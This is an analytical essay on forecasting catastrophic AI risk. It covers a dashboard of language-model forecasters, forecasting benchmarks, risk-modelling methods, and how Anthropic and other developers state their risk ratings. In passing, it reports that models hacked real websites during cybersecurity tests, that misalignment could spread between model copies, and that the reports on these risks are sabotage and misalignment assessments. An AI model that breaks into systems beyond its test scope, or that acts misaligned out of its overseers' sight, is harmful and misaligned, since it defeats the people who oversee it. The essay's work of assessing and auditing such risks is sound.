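In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, a dashboard on which language models estimate catastrophic risks. It uses the four models that score highest on a general capability index, with at most one from each model family. The first four were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro and Anthropic's Opus 5 and Fable 5.1. Each week, every model searches the web, reads sources, and submits its probabilities with a short explanation. The dashboard shows the median of their estimates.

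AIRO uses the same threshold as LEAP for a catastrophe, the death of a tenth of the population.

| Deadline | AIRO, AI catastrophe | LEAP experts, AI catastrophe | AIRO, any cause | LEAP experts, any cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 12 months | 0.01% | – | 0.04% | – |
| 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% | 1.1% | – |
| 2050 | 6% | 2% | 8.5% | 4.2% |
| 2100 | 12.3% | 5% | 19% | 10% |

Overall, the models' estimates are close to the experts' for 2030 but about three times the experts' for 2050. Individual models' estimates for 2050 range from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra).

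AIRO's figures imply a very sudden rise in the danger. The chance of an AI catastrophe is 0.01% over the first year, then averages about 0.14% a year until the end of 2030, 14 times as high. After that it only doubles, to about 0.28% a year up to 2050. A sharp rise could be right if AI improves very quickly, but it would also appear if the models produced a plausible-looking number for each deadline without keeping the numbers consistent with each other. Rounding in the smallest figure could account for some of the rise.

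AIRO runs every week, so it will soon have enough estimates to test, using Augenblick and Rabin's method, whether they move more than they should. Its designers will have to separate changes caused by events from changes caused by switching forecasters, because the median may jump when a new model enters the top four even if nothing has happened in the world.

The models also estimate how the risk depends on AI progress. Under the assumption that the best score on the capability index in six months would be at the 75th percentile of a model's own forecast, its estimate of the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 typically rose by a factor of 1.42. This could be useful to a regulator, because the actual score will be known within months.

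Agreement among language models is poor evidence that they are right. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models from 33 developers the question that the AI researchers had answered in 2023. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. The models had no web access, but 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters, and Kauk thinks the models were probably repeating their training data. More expensive models gave higher estimates, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. This may be because more capable models rate the danger higher, or only because they have absorbed different parts of the debate.

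### How accurate AI forecasters are

The Forecasting Research Institute bases its case for AIRO on how well AI now forecasts other things. Its test, ForecastBench, has "dataset" questions, which computers generate from series such as share prices and economic statistics, and "market" questions, which come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system was also the first AI to rank above superforecasters on market questions.

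Good Judgment, the company that employs many superforecasters, disputes the comparison. The superforecasters last took part in 2024 and today's systems answer different questions, so the institute has to adjust for the difference. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that those superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, even though their accuracy comes from teamwork and updating. The institute agrees that its adjustment becomes less reliable with time, and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

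Another complaint is that the systems can see the market price before they answer a market question. According to Good Judgment, one older model's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it saw. In *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) checked the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by August. Of those with enough results, 442 did worse than the price, and none did better by more than luck could explain. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. There is no well-tested market price for an AI catastrophe, so a score on market questions may overstate how well a system would do without a price to start from.

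Metaculus avoids the problem of an old human baseline by having its professional forecasters answer the same new questions as the bots, while hiding the professionals' answers. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of the ten best bots with a team of ten professionals. On yes-or-no questions, the score is 100 times the logarithm of the ratio between the two teams' probabilities for what happened. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots were 20 points behind, meaning they typically gave the outcome 18% less probability than the professionals did. By summer 2026 they were 0.26 points behind, a difference of about a quarter of 1%, which is far too small to be statistically significant. Four of the professionals still individually beat every bot.

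In September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. The winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, had spent less than 150 hours on it, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. AI is now about as good as the best human forecasters on questions that resolve within a few months.

That record supports AIRO's estimates only weakly, for several reasons:

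- **Time.** The cup's questions resolve within four months, and AIRO forecasts up to 2100. Testing AI on old long-range questions is difficult because a model may already know the answers. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of Metaculus's research, cites evidence that models can't convincingly pretend not to know something.
- **Conditions.** The Forecasting Research Institute found in about 2025 that models did much worse on conditional forecasts than on ordinary ones, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. They have probably improved, but a new test is still under way.
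- **The subject.** Good forecasters, both human and AI, have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. As an example, Astral Codex Ten cites their forecast in summer 2026 that AI had only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem that year.
- **Rarity.** A few hundred ordinary questions say almost nothing about whether a forecaster can tell 0.5% from 5%. The finding by Merrill and colleagues that more capable models can be worse at forecasting the full range of outcomes is an additional reason for doubt.

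AIRO's estimates therefore deserve about the same weight as those of a well-read human forecaster with an excellent record on short-term questions. They are also not independent of the human estimates, because models that search the web can read LEAP's results before they answer.

### Building an estimate from parts

Surveys ask experts for the final number. A risk model instead splits it into parts that experts may know more about. The nonprofit SaferAI has built nine such models for cyberattacks that use AI. Its method has six steps, which this example applies to ransomware with invented figures:

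1. Analysts write a scenario. Criminal groups use a language model to break into companies, lock their data and demand payment.
2. They divide the scenario into factors that they can measure or estimate: the number of groups, the attacks each makes in a year, the share that succeed and the loss from each success.
3. They estimate the baseline, meaning the risk without AI. If 100 groups each make 20 attacks, 5% succeed and each success costs $1 million, the yearly loss is $100 million.
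4. They choose a measurable indicator of what a model can do, such as its score on the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench.
5. Experts estimate how a model with a given score would change each factor. Suppose they multiply the number of groups by 1.2, attacks by 1.5, the success rate by 1.4 and losses by 1.2.
6. A computer combines the factors. The central estimate is now about $302 million a year, and drawing thousands of values from the experts' ranges shows how far the total could be from that.

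A model like this is easier to criticise than a single number from a survey. A critic who thinks AI barely affects the success rate can change that factor from 1.4 to 1, which lowers the total to $216 million. Companies and insurers have records of past attacks, so analysts can also check the baseline against real losses.

The fifth step is the hardest to check. In the biology trial, models that did very well on written tests helped novices in the laboratory much less than most forecasters had expected. Experts who read too much into a Cybench score could similarly overestimate how much a model would help inexperienced hackers.

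Errors also grow when a model multiplies its estimates together. Suppose each of the four multipliers in step 5 could be wrong by a factor of 1.5 in either direction. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the total could be wrong by a factor of about 1.5² = 2.25, giving a range of $134 million to $680 million. But if the experts are too optimistic or too pessimistic about all four, the total could be wrong by a factor of 1.5⁴, or about 5, giving a range of $60 million to $1.5 billion. The low end of that range is below the baseline, so we couldn't conclude from the model that AI makes things worse. Errors in the same direction are quite likely, because the same experts usually estimate several of the multipliers.

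Models of a global catastrophe need longer chains with much wider ranges. Suppose a catastrophe requires five steps, each with a median probability of 20% that could be wrong by a factor of three. If the errors are independent, the chain's median probability is about 0.03%, but its mean is about 0.1%, because a few combinations of high values raise it. Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, argues that such means are misleading and that analysts should show the whole distribution. Bates puts the risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6%, and thinks we more likely than not live in a world where it is below 3%.

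Showing the distribution is a good idea, but a developer that wants to minimise its expected loss still needs the mean. In the earlier example, a pause was worthwhile if the risk was above 0.4%. A one-in-ten chance that the risk is 10% is enough to justify that pause, even if the risk is otherwise zero, because the mean risk is then 1%.

Catastrophe models also lack the records that SaferAI's cyber models can use as a baseline. titotal notes in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that extrapolating from deaths caused by AI so far would probably give a very low chance of extinction. But that estimate would describe today's technology, and people are mostly worried about future AI.

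Analysts who can't agree on one model could average several. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which came out of a workshop on the technical foundations of the field, cites work on Bayesian model averaging, which gives more weight to the models that have best predicted past data. Meteorologists use it to combine weather models, and they can update the weights with each day's weather. For AI catastrophes, the weights would hardly change, because even ten years without one are only slightly more likely if the yearly risk is 0.3% than if it is 1.5%. Analysts would learn more by averaging models of smaller harms, such as ransomware losses, which produce new data every year.

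### Language models in place of experts

SaferAI has also used language models to simulate the experts in step 5. A simulated Delphi panel costs very little, can answer hundreds of questions in an afternoon, and can be rerun whenever a new model comes out. An analyst would want to compare its answers with those of real experts and, where possible, with outcomes before relying on it.

Kauk's survey allows a comparison with experts on one question, although the models answered as themselves and did not play the part of experts.

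| | AI researchers | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 5% | 10% |
| Mean | 16.2% | 10.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 0% to 70% | 3.5% to 15.8% |
| Standard deviation | 23.0 points | 4.6 points |

The models' answers were reasonably centred, between the researchers' median and mean, but varied only a fifth as much. A risk model that uses a simulated panel with this fault will look far too precise. If the range for each multiplier in the ransomware example shrank to a fifth of its width on a logarithmic scale, a factor of 1.5 would become 1.08. Without any new evidence about ransomware, the range for the total loss would shrink from $134–680 million to about $257–355 million.

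Kauk asked each model the same question five times and found that averaging the answers made the result considerably more stable, but averaging doesn't remove an error that every answer shares. Asking the models to answer as members of different professions may produce more variety, but it doesn't give them separate evidence.

Even close agreement with a human panel would show only that language models can predict what experts say. Seed questions like Cooke's would be a stronger test. SaferAI or a developer could ask both panels to estimate figures that will be known within weeks, such as how often a new model succeeds at each stage of a simulated attack, and then compare the panels' calibration.

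### Whether governments should use these probabilities

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on any of these estimates. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they say that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic only by pointing to similar past events, deriving it from a reliable theory, or asking the sceptic to trust the forecaster's judgement.

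Insurers can estimate the risk of car accidents from past ones, but human extinction by AI has no close precedent. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the usual substitutes, such as animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, because they provide no evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids using theory, because they have observed thousands of small impacts, can extrapolate to large ones and can use physics to estimate the damage. There is no comparable theory of technological progress and politics, so AI forecasters have to rely on judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor found that forecasters in the 2022 tournament mostly offered the same kind of speculation that anyone might, and they think a democratic government needs a better justification before it imposes burdensome restrictions, such as a ban on releasing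 models openly.

They argue that a track record can't show whether these judgements are reliable, because scoring rules barely penalise overestimates of tiny risks. In their example, one forecaster always gives the true probability, and another does the same except that they never go below 1%. To be 95% sure that the first forecaster gets the better score, an organiser would need about a hundred million questions with the log score, or about a trillion with the Brier score.

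Those numbers are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answer the same ones, most of the luck affects both equally and cancels out. A tournament that asked only about events with a true probability below 1% would then need roughly 1,000 questions with the Brier score or 1,400 with the log score. That is still far more than human tournaments contain, but an AI forecaster could answer them all in a few days. Such a test could show whether AIRO's models systematically overestimate the probability of rare events, although accurate forecasts of other rare events would not prove that the models can forecast an AI catastrophe accurately.

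Narayanan and Kapoor also expect the published estimates to be too high. People who believe that AI will transform the world are more likely to work on it, and those who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Future forecasters may also start from earlier studies' published medians, which could make the estimates converge without new evidence.

In *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, Molly Hickman replied that probabilities make people accountable. If experts state numbers about AI progress, others can see who is usually right, which is impossible with words like "serious risk". This works less well for extinction than for questions that resolve in a year or two, where Narayanan and Kapoor agree that forecasts are useful.

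Another reply, which Aryeh Englander made in a comment on AI Snake Oil, the blog where the essay appeared, is that uncertainty counts against confident claims on either side. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase existential risk, which is a confident claim about a risk they consider impossible to estimate. Their essay already partly answers this objection by putting the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict people's freedom, but someone could accept that position about political legitimacy and still think the risk is high.

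Decision-makers also rely on a number even when they decline to state one. In the pause example, a developer that releases its model is acting as if the risk were below 0.4%, even if nobody has written that down. Narayanan and Kapoor come close to naming a figure themselves. When Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the risk at only 15%, they commented that this was about a thousand times too high to count as optimism, which would put the limit for an optimist at around 0.015%.

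However, an action implies only a limit on the estimated risk, and that limit depends on what the action is expected to achieve. Suppose the tournament's two medians, 0.38% and 3%, were estimates of the risk in the pause example. Releasing would be better by 0.05 units at 0.38%, and pausing would be better by 6.5 units at 3%, so a developer could reasonably pause without deciding which group was right. But this assumes that a pause halves the risk. If restrictions increase the risk, as Narayanan and Kapoor believe, pausing is a mistake whatever the probability.

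A survey about the chance of extinction can't settle that disagreement. A reader of the essay made the related point that an estimate used for policy needs a clear baseline. Economists can describe a world that makes no effort to cut emissions, but it is unclear what "no safety work" would mean for AI, because companies try to make their systems controllable anyway to sell products that follow instructions. The MIT study had a similar problem because it asked experts to imagine "pragmatic" safeguards without saying what they were. The experts expected those safeguards to cut the chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities from 21.5% to about 12%, but each may have had a different policy in mind. A government would learn more by asking about one specific measure at a time.

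## How AI companies state and support their risk ratings

Anthropic's voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose third version took effect in February 2026, requires the company to publish a risk report every three to six months. The policy does not set a scale for the ratings in these reports or require probabilities.

A report must cover every model the public can use and any internal model that adds significant risk. For each threat, Anthropic describes how the harm could happen, what its models can do, what safeguards it uses and how much risk remains. It must then say whether the benefits justify that risk. Company experts write the draft, and separate staff look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy approve the report, then share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees help choose the board.

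The policy requires outside review only when a report meets two conditions. The report covers a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year, and its public version leaves out so much that readers couldn't judge the conclusions for themselves.

In each report, Anthropic must also review changes in its safeguards, models it began using between reports, and goals it missed. The policy doesn't require it to check whether its earlier ratings were right. Anthropic has promised to grade its progress on safety goals publicly, and it could also publicly grade the accuracy of its earlier ratings.

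### How a survey of 16 people supported "very low"

In its February 2026 report, Anthropic reached its "very low" rating for automated research in four steps:

1. A catastrophe of this kind would require a model that can fully automate research in an important field.
2. AI research is the field Anthropic understands best, and it can serve as an early proxy for the others.
3. Claude Opus 4.6 can't replace even an entry-level researcher at Anthropic.
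4. The risk is therefore very low.

The third step had become hard to establish by testing. Opus 4.6 got full or nearly full marks on most tasks in one internal research set. On another set it scored 0.613, just above 0.6, the score at which Anthropic could no longer use the test to rule out that the model matched an entry-level researcher. Anthropic also tracked how fast its models were improving and saw steady progress, but had low confidence in that estimate.

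The remaining evidence was a survey in which Anthropic asked 16 technical staff whether better tools and supporting software could turn the model into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Anthropic reported that none of them thought so. They said the model couldn't manage vague, week-long tasks by itself and had too little knowledge of the organisation to set priorities. They also estimated that the model made them 30% to 700% more productive, with a median of 100%.

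METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) is largely about this survey. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so a respondent who saw a 1% chance had to choose the same answer as one who saw a 45% chance.

A 45% chance of an automated junior researcher is much less alarming than a 45% chance of catastrophe, because a lot would still have to go wrong afterwards. But the rating depends on how likely catastrophe would be once such a researcher existed. In the earlier pause example, the developer should pause if the risk is above 0.4%. If the chance of an automated junior researcher is 40%, the risk stays below that limit only if catastrophe would follow in fewer than 1 in 100 cases. If the chance is 1%, catastrophe could follow in up to 40 in 100 cases before the risk exceeded the limit. The survey couldn't distinguish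 a 40% chance from a 1% chance.

Five of the 16 people first gave answers that implied more risk. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of the five never directly answered the question, and Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". In the summary of its original review, METR objected that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. It would have been more accurate to report that 15 people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one gave no direct answer.

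Following up only with people who gave high answers can bias a survey even if nobody feels pressured. Suppose six people misread the question, and three answer too high and three too low. The follow-up corrects the three high answers and leaves the three low ones in the data. METR saw only summaries of the conversations, but it had no reason to think Anthropic had pushed people hard, so it classed this as a minor issue.

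The survey's wording also leaned towards a reassuring answer. It was titled "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", and staff read in its first lines that their answers were a main input for ruling ASL-4 in or out. (ASL-4 was a safety level in Anthropic's older policy that called for stricter safeguards.) The most important question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR also doubted that staff could judge such things accurately, partly because developers in its own trial had badly misjudged how much AI sped them up.

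METR found weaknesses in the first two steps of the argument as well. Anthropic gave no explicit reason to think that AI research would become dangerous before, say, research on biological weapons. And a model could speed up AI progress enormously without full automation. The pace might become dangerous if the model did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results, even if humans still chose the direction of research.

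METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, but relied heavily on evidence from outside Anthropic's report. METR had tested the model itself, and by late April the public had used it for months without any credible account of it automating research in a dangerous field. METR would probably have disagreed with the rating if it had used only the evidence in the report. Anthropic had published its conclusion in February, when much of the evidence that convinced METR did not yet exist.

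It is also unclear how closely the two organisations agree, because both could accept "very low" even if one meant 1 in 200 and the other meant 1 in 20,000. The conditions of the review also matter. Anthropic had the right to veto publication during this pilot, though it did not use the veto and removed nothing. METR said it wanted future reviews to allow redactions but no general veto.

### From "very low" to "low"

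Anthropic has repeatedly rated the risk from misaligned models since late 2025, starting with *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025).

| Date | Main models | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Models in use in summer 2025 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for earlier models |
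| June 2026 | Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Very low, after a correction |
| August 2026 | Mythos 5 and Model 2 | Low |
| Later in 2026 | Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | Low |

The April rating shows how coarse the scale is. Anthropic thought Mythos Preview was riskier than its predecessors, partly because people used it with less supervision, but the rating stayed the same, so Anthropic had to add a phrase to say the risk was higher. In June, before the correction described earlier, Anthropic wrote in the summary for the next models that the risk "remains" low, although the previous rating was "very low". Perhaps the writer thought of the two ratings as the same.

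Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the August report, explains how Anthropic reached its new rating. Anthropic divided misalignment into several kinds. For each kind, the risk is the chance that it occurs, multiplied by the expected harm if it does and by the share of that harm that nobody prevents. This formula could have produced a number, but Anthropic described most of the inputs in words. For example, it considered severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour broadly "very unlikely", and thought the harm from it "somewhat likely" to be mitigated.

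Suppose one reader takes these phrases to mean a 5% chance of the misalignment and a 40% chance that safeguards fail, while another reads them as 1% and 20%. If a safeguard failure would lead to catastrophe 30% of the time, the first reader calculates a 0.6% risk of catastrophe and the second calculates 0.06%. The first figure is above the 0.4% limit in the pause example, and the second is far below it.

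The ratings also conflict with each other. Anthropic judged the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment to be "low". Mowshowitz points out that the total risk must then be at least "low", yet Anthropic wrote that its arguments probably still supported "very low". It chose "low" because its models had hacked real websites during recent cybersecurity tests, which made it less certain. Anthropic later acknowledged that its checks before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe.

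According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic gave Mythos 5 access to internal messages and documents and asked it to review the draft. The model wrote that the decision to raise the rating "was genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides. Listing those people's probabilities would have shown how much they disagreed.

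The biological rating changed because the filters meant to stop models from helping with biological weapons did not run on Anthropic's human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. On these platforms, contractors talk to models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced around 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the logging of suspicious conversations, so nobody noticed the filters were off.

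Anthropic later had a model search the transcripts, and the model flagged 1,197 as high risk. Of these, 757 came from the company's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest from deliberate safety testing. Staff read those 62 and a sample of the others and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised the real-world risk, but that similar unknown problems were now more likely. It therefore retroactively changed its February rating from "very low" to "low".

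The rating for automated research also became "low". Anthropic was less confident in this rating than before because, as Axios reports, its most concrete tests no longer detected improvements from one model to the next. A newer test, CoBench, still did. It gives a model past problems from Anthropic's own work and measures how often the model finds the cause. Mowshowitz reports that Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5, and that Anthropic thinks a model scoring 85% could fully replace its research staff.

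For novel biological weapons, Anthropic estimated a 1% to 10% chance that a given well-resourced group would attempt to make such a weapon, a 1% to 10% chance that an attempt would succeed, and a 5% to 20% chance per decade that someone would then use or accidentally release it. Multiplying these gives a chance of between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each group. Anthropic's overall estimates ranged from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which would fit about ten such groups.

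That range spans a factor of 400, but a critic can at least say which part is wrong. Mowshowitz, for example, thinks the estimated chance of use or accidental release is far too low, given the history of such programmes, and that a large state would be much more likely to make an attempt if it expected to succeed.

Anthropic kept the misalignment rating at "low" for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, again citing its uncertainty after the cybersecurity incidents.

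### Good updating or earlier overconfidence

A forecaster who raises an estimate may be responding well to new information. Someone with a rational estimate of 0.1% will sometimes learn something that raises it to 0.5%. The earlier rule on how far a signpost can move an estimate implies that this should happen at most one time in five, and that a rise from 0.01% to 1% should happen at most one time in a hundred.

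A single revision from "very low" to "low" is unremarkable if "low" means five times the risk, but it is strong evidence that the earlier rating was overconfident if "low" means a hundred times the risk. Mowshowitz notes that neither phrase seems to have a strict definition, so an outsider can't tell which of these happened, and possibly nobody at Anthropic can either.

The misalignment ratings are particularly hard to interpret because they cover different models. The February rating was mainly about Opus 4.6, and the August rating was mainly about Mythos 5 and Model 2, which are more capable. The risk could have risen between February and August even if the February rating was right.

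The biological revision is a cleaner test because Anthropic changed its rating for the same models as of the same date. The filters were already off on those platforms when it published the February report, and it had not considered the platforms as a source of risk. This looks more like overconfidence. A careful forecaster would have allowed for undiscovered gaps. Perhaps Anthropic did, but readers can't tell from "very low" how much it allowed for them.

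A longer record would make it easier to tell whether Anthropic keeps raising its ratings of models it has already assessed and almost never lowers them. If so, it is probably underestimating risks at first. If the ratings were numerical, an outsider could run Augenblick and Rabin's test on the changes.

### What other developers publish

OpenAI and Google DeepMind mostly report what their models can do instead of rating the overall risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets "high" and "critical" levels of capability in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, and a model that reaches a level needs stronger safeguards. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses similar "critical capability levels". According to Axios, OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model in August 2026 because it could not rule out that the model had critical cyber capabilities.

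A claim that a model has not reached a clearly defined level of ability is easier to test than a rating of "very low risk". But it leaves out how likely people are to misuse the ability and how well the safeguards work, so a reader who wants to know the chance of a catastrophe has to estimate both.

Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* compares several developers' documents. OpenAI's document on GPT-5.5 contained much more evidence about loss of control than xAI's on Grok 4.1, including evidence about monitoring. Meta's was better still because it combined the evidence on Muse Spark into an overall assessment. Anthropic analysed the danger that misalignment could spread between copies of Mythos Preview while people are using it, but Redwood Research complains that Anthropic barely took this analysis into account in its overall rating.

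Developers' general safety policies are often too vague to check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored them against risk management practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every point would have scored 54%. The policies made it hard to predict what a company would do, or to tell afterwards whether it had kept its promises. A forecasting question about either would therefore be hard to resolve.

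Outside evaluators can compare companies more evenly by assessing the same danger at each. In its report on four companies in early 2026, METR assessed the danger that AI agents inside each company might start running without permission. If evaluators also asked all four companies for probabilities on the same questions, they could compare the companies' calibration too.

### A staff survey that could be scored

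METR recommended that Anthropic survey more people, use neutral wording, and offer either an answer such as "<1%" or a free choice of percentage. With a few more changes, the survey could also give staff a track record:

1. The company draws a random sample of staff who have used the model for at least 20 hours, and records how much access each person had.
2. People can enter any probability down to 0.1%. They see the same figure as odds (1 in 1,000), since the format can strongly affect answers about small risks.
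3. The title is neutral, such as "Staff forecasts, first quarter". Half of the sample gives the chance that a model can do something and the other half gives the chance that it can't, to check for the bias towards "true" that Friedman found.
4. An outside organisation receives everyone's first answers before managers see them. Any follow-up goes to people chosen at random, and the company publishes the answers from before and after it.
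5. People outside the company agree the resolution criteria in advance and judge the outcomes.

The question about replacing a junior researcher would need the most revision, because nobody can observe whether a model "could be made into" one. To make the answer checkable, one could give the model and new employees the same 20 week-long research tasks, and ask for the probability that outside reviewers who don't know who did the work will rate the model's at least as highly as the employees'.

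Other questions could use results that the company will have anyway:

| Question for the next three to six months | What resolves it |
|---|---|
| Will a new model score at least 75% on CoBench? | An outside evaluator runs the test |
| Will the company find another channel on which its biological filters were off for over a month? | Outside auditors read the incident log |
| Will a model break into a real system during the next 100,000 cybersecurity test runs? | Outside auditors check the logs |
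| Will the next risk report give misalignment a higher rating? | The published report |

Past incidents give forecasters a starting point for some of these questions. A letter from Rep. Casar's office (2026) to Anthropic refers to the company's review of 141,006 test runs and the three incidents it disclosed. At that rate, 100,000 similar runs would produce about two incidents. If the runs were independent, the chance of at least one incident would be 88%. Someone who put that chance at 5% would be claiming that new safeguards had cut the rate about 40-fold, and the results of the runs would soon test that claim.

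Suppose that in February 2026 two employees had forecast whether Anthropic's next report would raise the misalignment rating. One said 5% and the other said 30%. The rating rose, so their Brier scores would be

(0.05 − 1)² = 0.9025

(0.30 − 1)² = 0.49

If the rating had stayed the same, the 5% forecast would have scored 0.0025 and the 30% forecast 0.09. Someone who always says 5% will therefore beat someone who always says 30% only if the rating rises in fewer than 17.5% of reports. One result proves little, since the rise was only six times as probable under the 30% forecast as under the 5% forecast. But 25 questions every quarter would produce 200 results in two years, while Anthropic's four ratings alone would take at least 12 years to produce that many.

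The question about the next rating is useful only if the rating words have fixed meanings. A company might define "very low" as a risk below 0.1% a year and "low" as 0.1% to 1%, and publish its numerical estimate with the rating. It could then use the forecasts to check its current rating. Suppose staff think there is a 40% chance that the company will raise its estimate for the same models from 0.1% to 0.5%, and a 60% chance that it will leave the estimate unchanged. Their own estimate should already be 0.26% (0.4 × 0.5% + 0.6 × 0.1%).

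The survey should also ask for the probability of a catastrophe, although nobody can score the answer. Readers could then see whether the staff with the best records on the other questions are more or less worried than their colleagues.

### Objections to publishing the numbers

Company lawyers may not want a written record of employees' fears. If staff had put the chance of a security incident at 30% and one then happened, a court or a congressional committee could ask why the company went ahead. In its letter, Rep. Casar's office asks whether anyone inside or outside Anthropic had warned the company that it was at risk of such an incident. The legal risk is real, but a company can't remove it by refusing to ask staff, because worried employees already write messages to each other. Publishing the spread of answers without names would protect individuals. A legislature could also limit the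 use of sealed forecasts in lawsuits, as long as the company acted on the warnings in them.

Staff could also game the survey. An employee who wants the model released may report a low risk. The company could choose easy questions to improve its record, and managers who decide the next rating could make their own forecasts come true. Outsiders should therefore choose most of the questions, and people's forecasts of ratings they set themselves should not be scored. An employee could still lie on the catastrophe question, but someone who skews every answer in the same direction would build up a poor record on the other questions.

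Commercial pressure is harder to deal with. If one developer publishes a 2% risk and its rival writes "low", customers and investors may punish the more open company even if the rival's risk is higher. Anthropic makes a similar argument in its policy, where it declines to commit to its strictest recommendations alone because developers with weaker protections would then set the pace. The best solution is for every developer to answer the same questions and publish at the same time.

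An outside auditor that worked with all the developers could ask each company the same questions, keep the sealed answers and judge the outcomes. It would need access to incident logs and unpublished test results, and the right to publish the scores even if a company objected.
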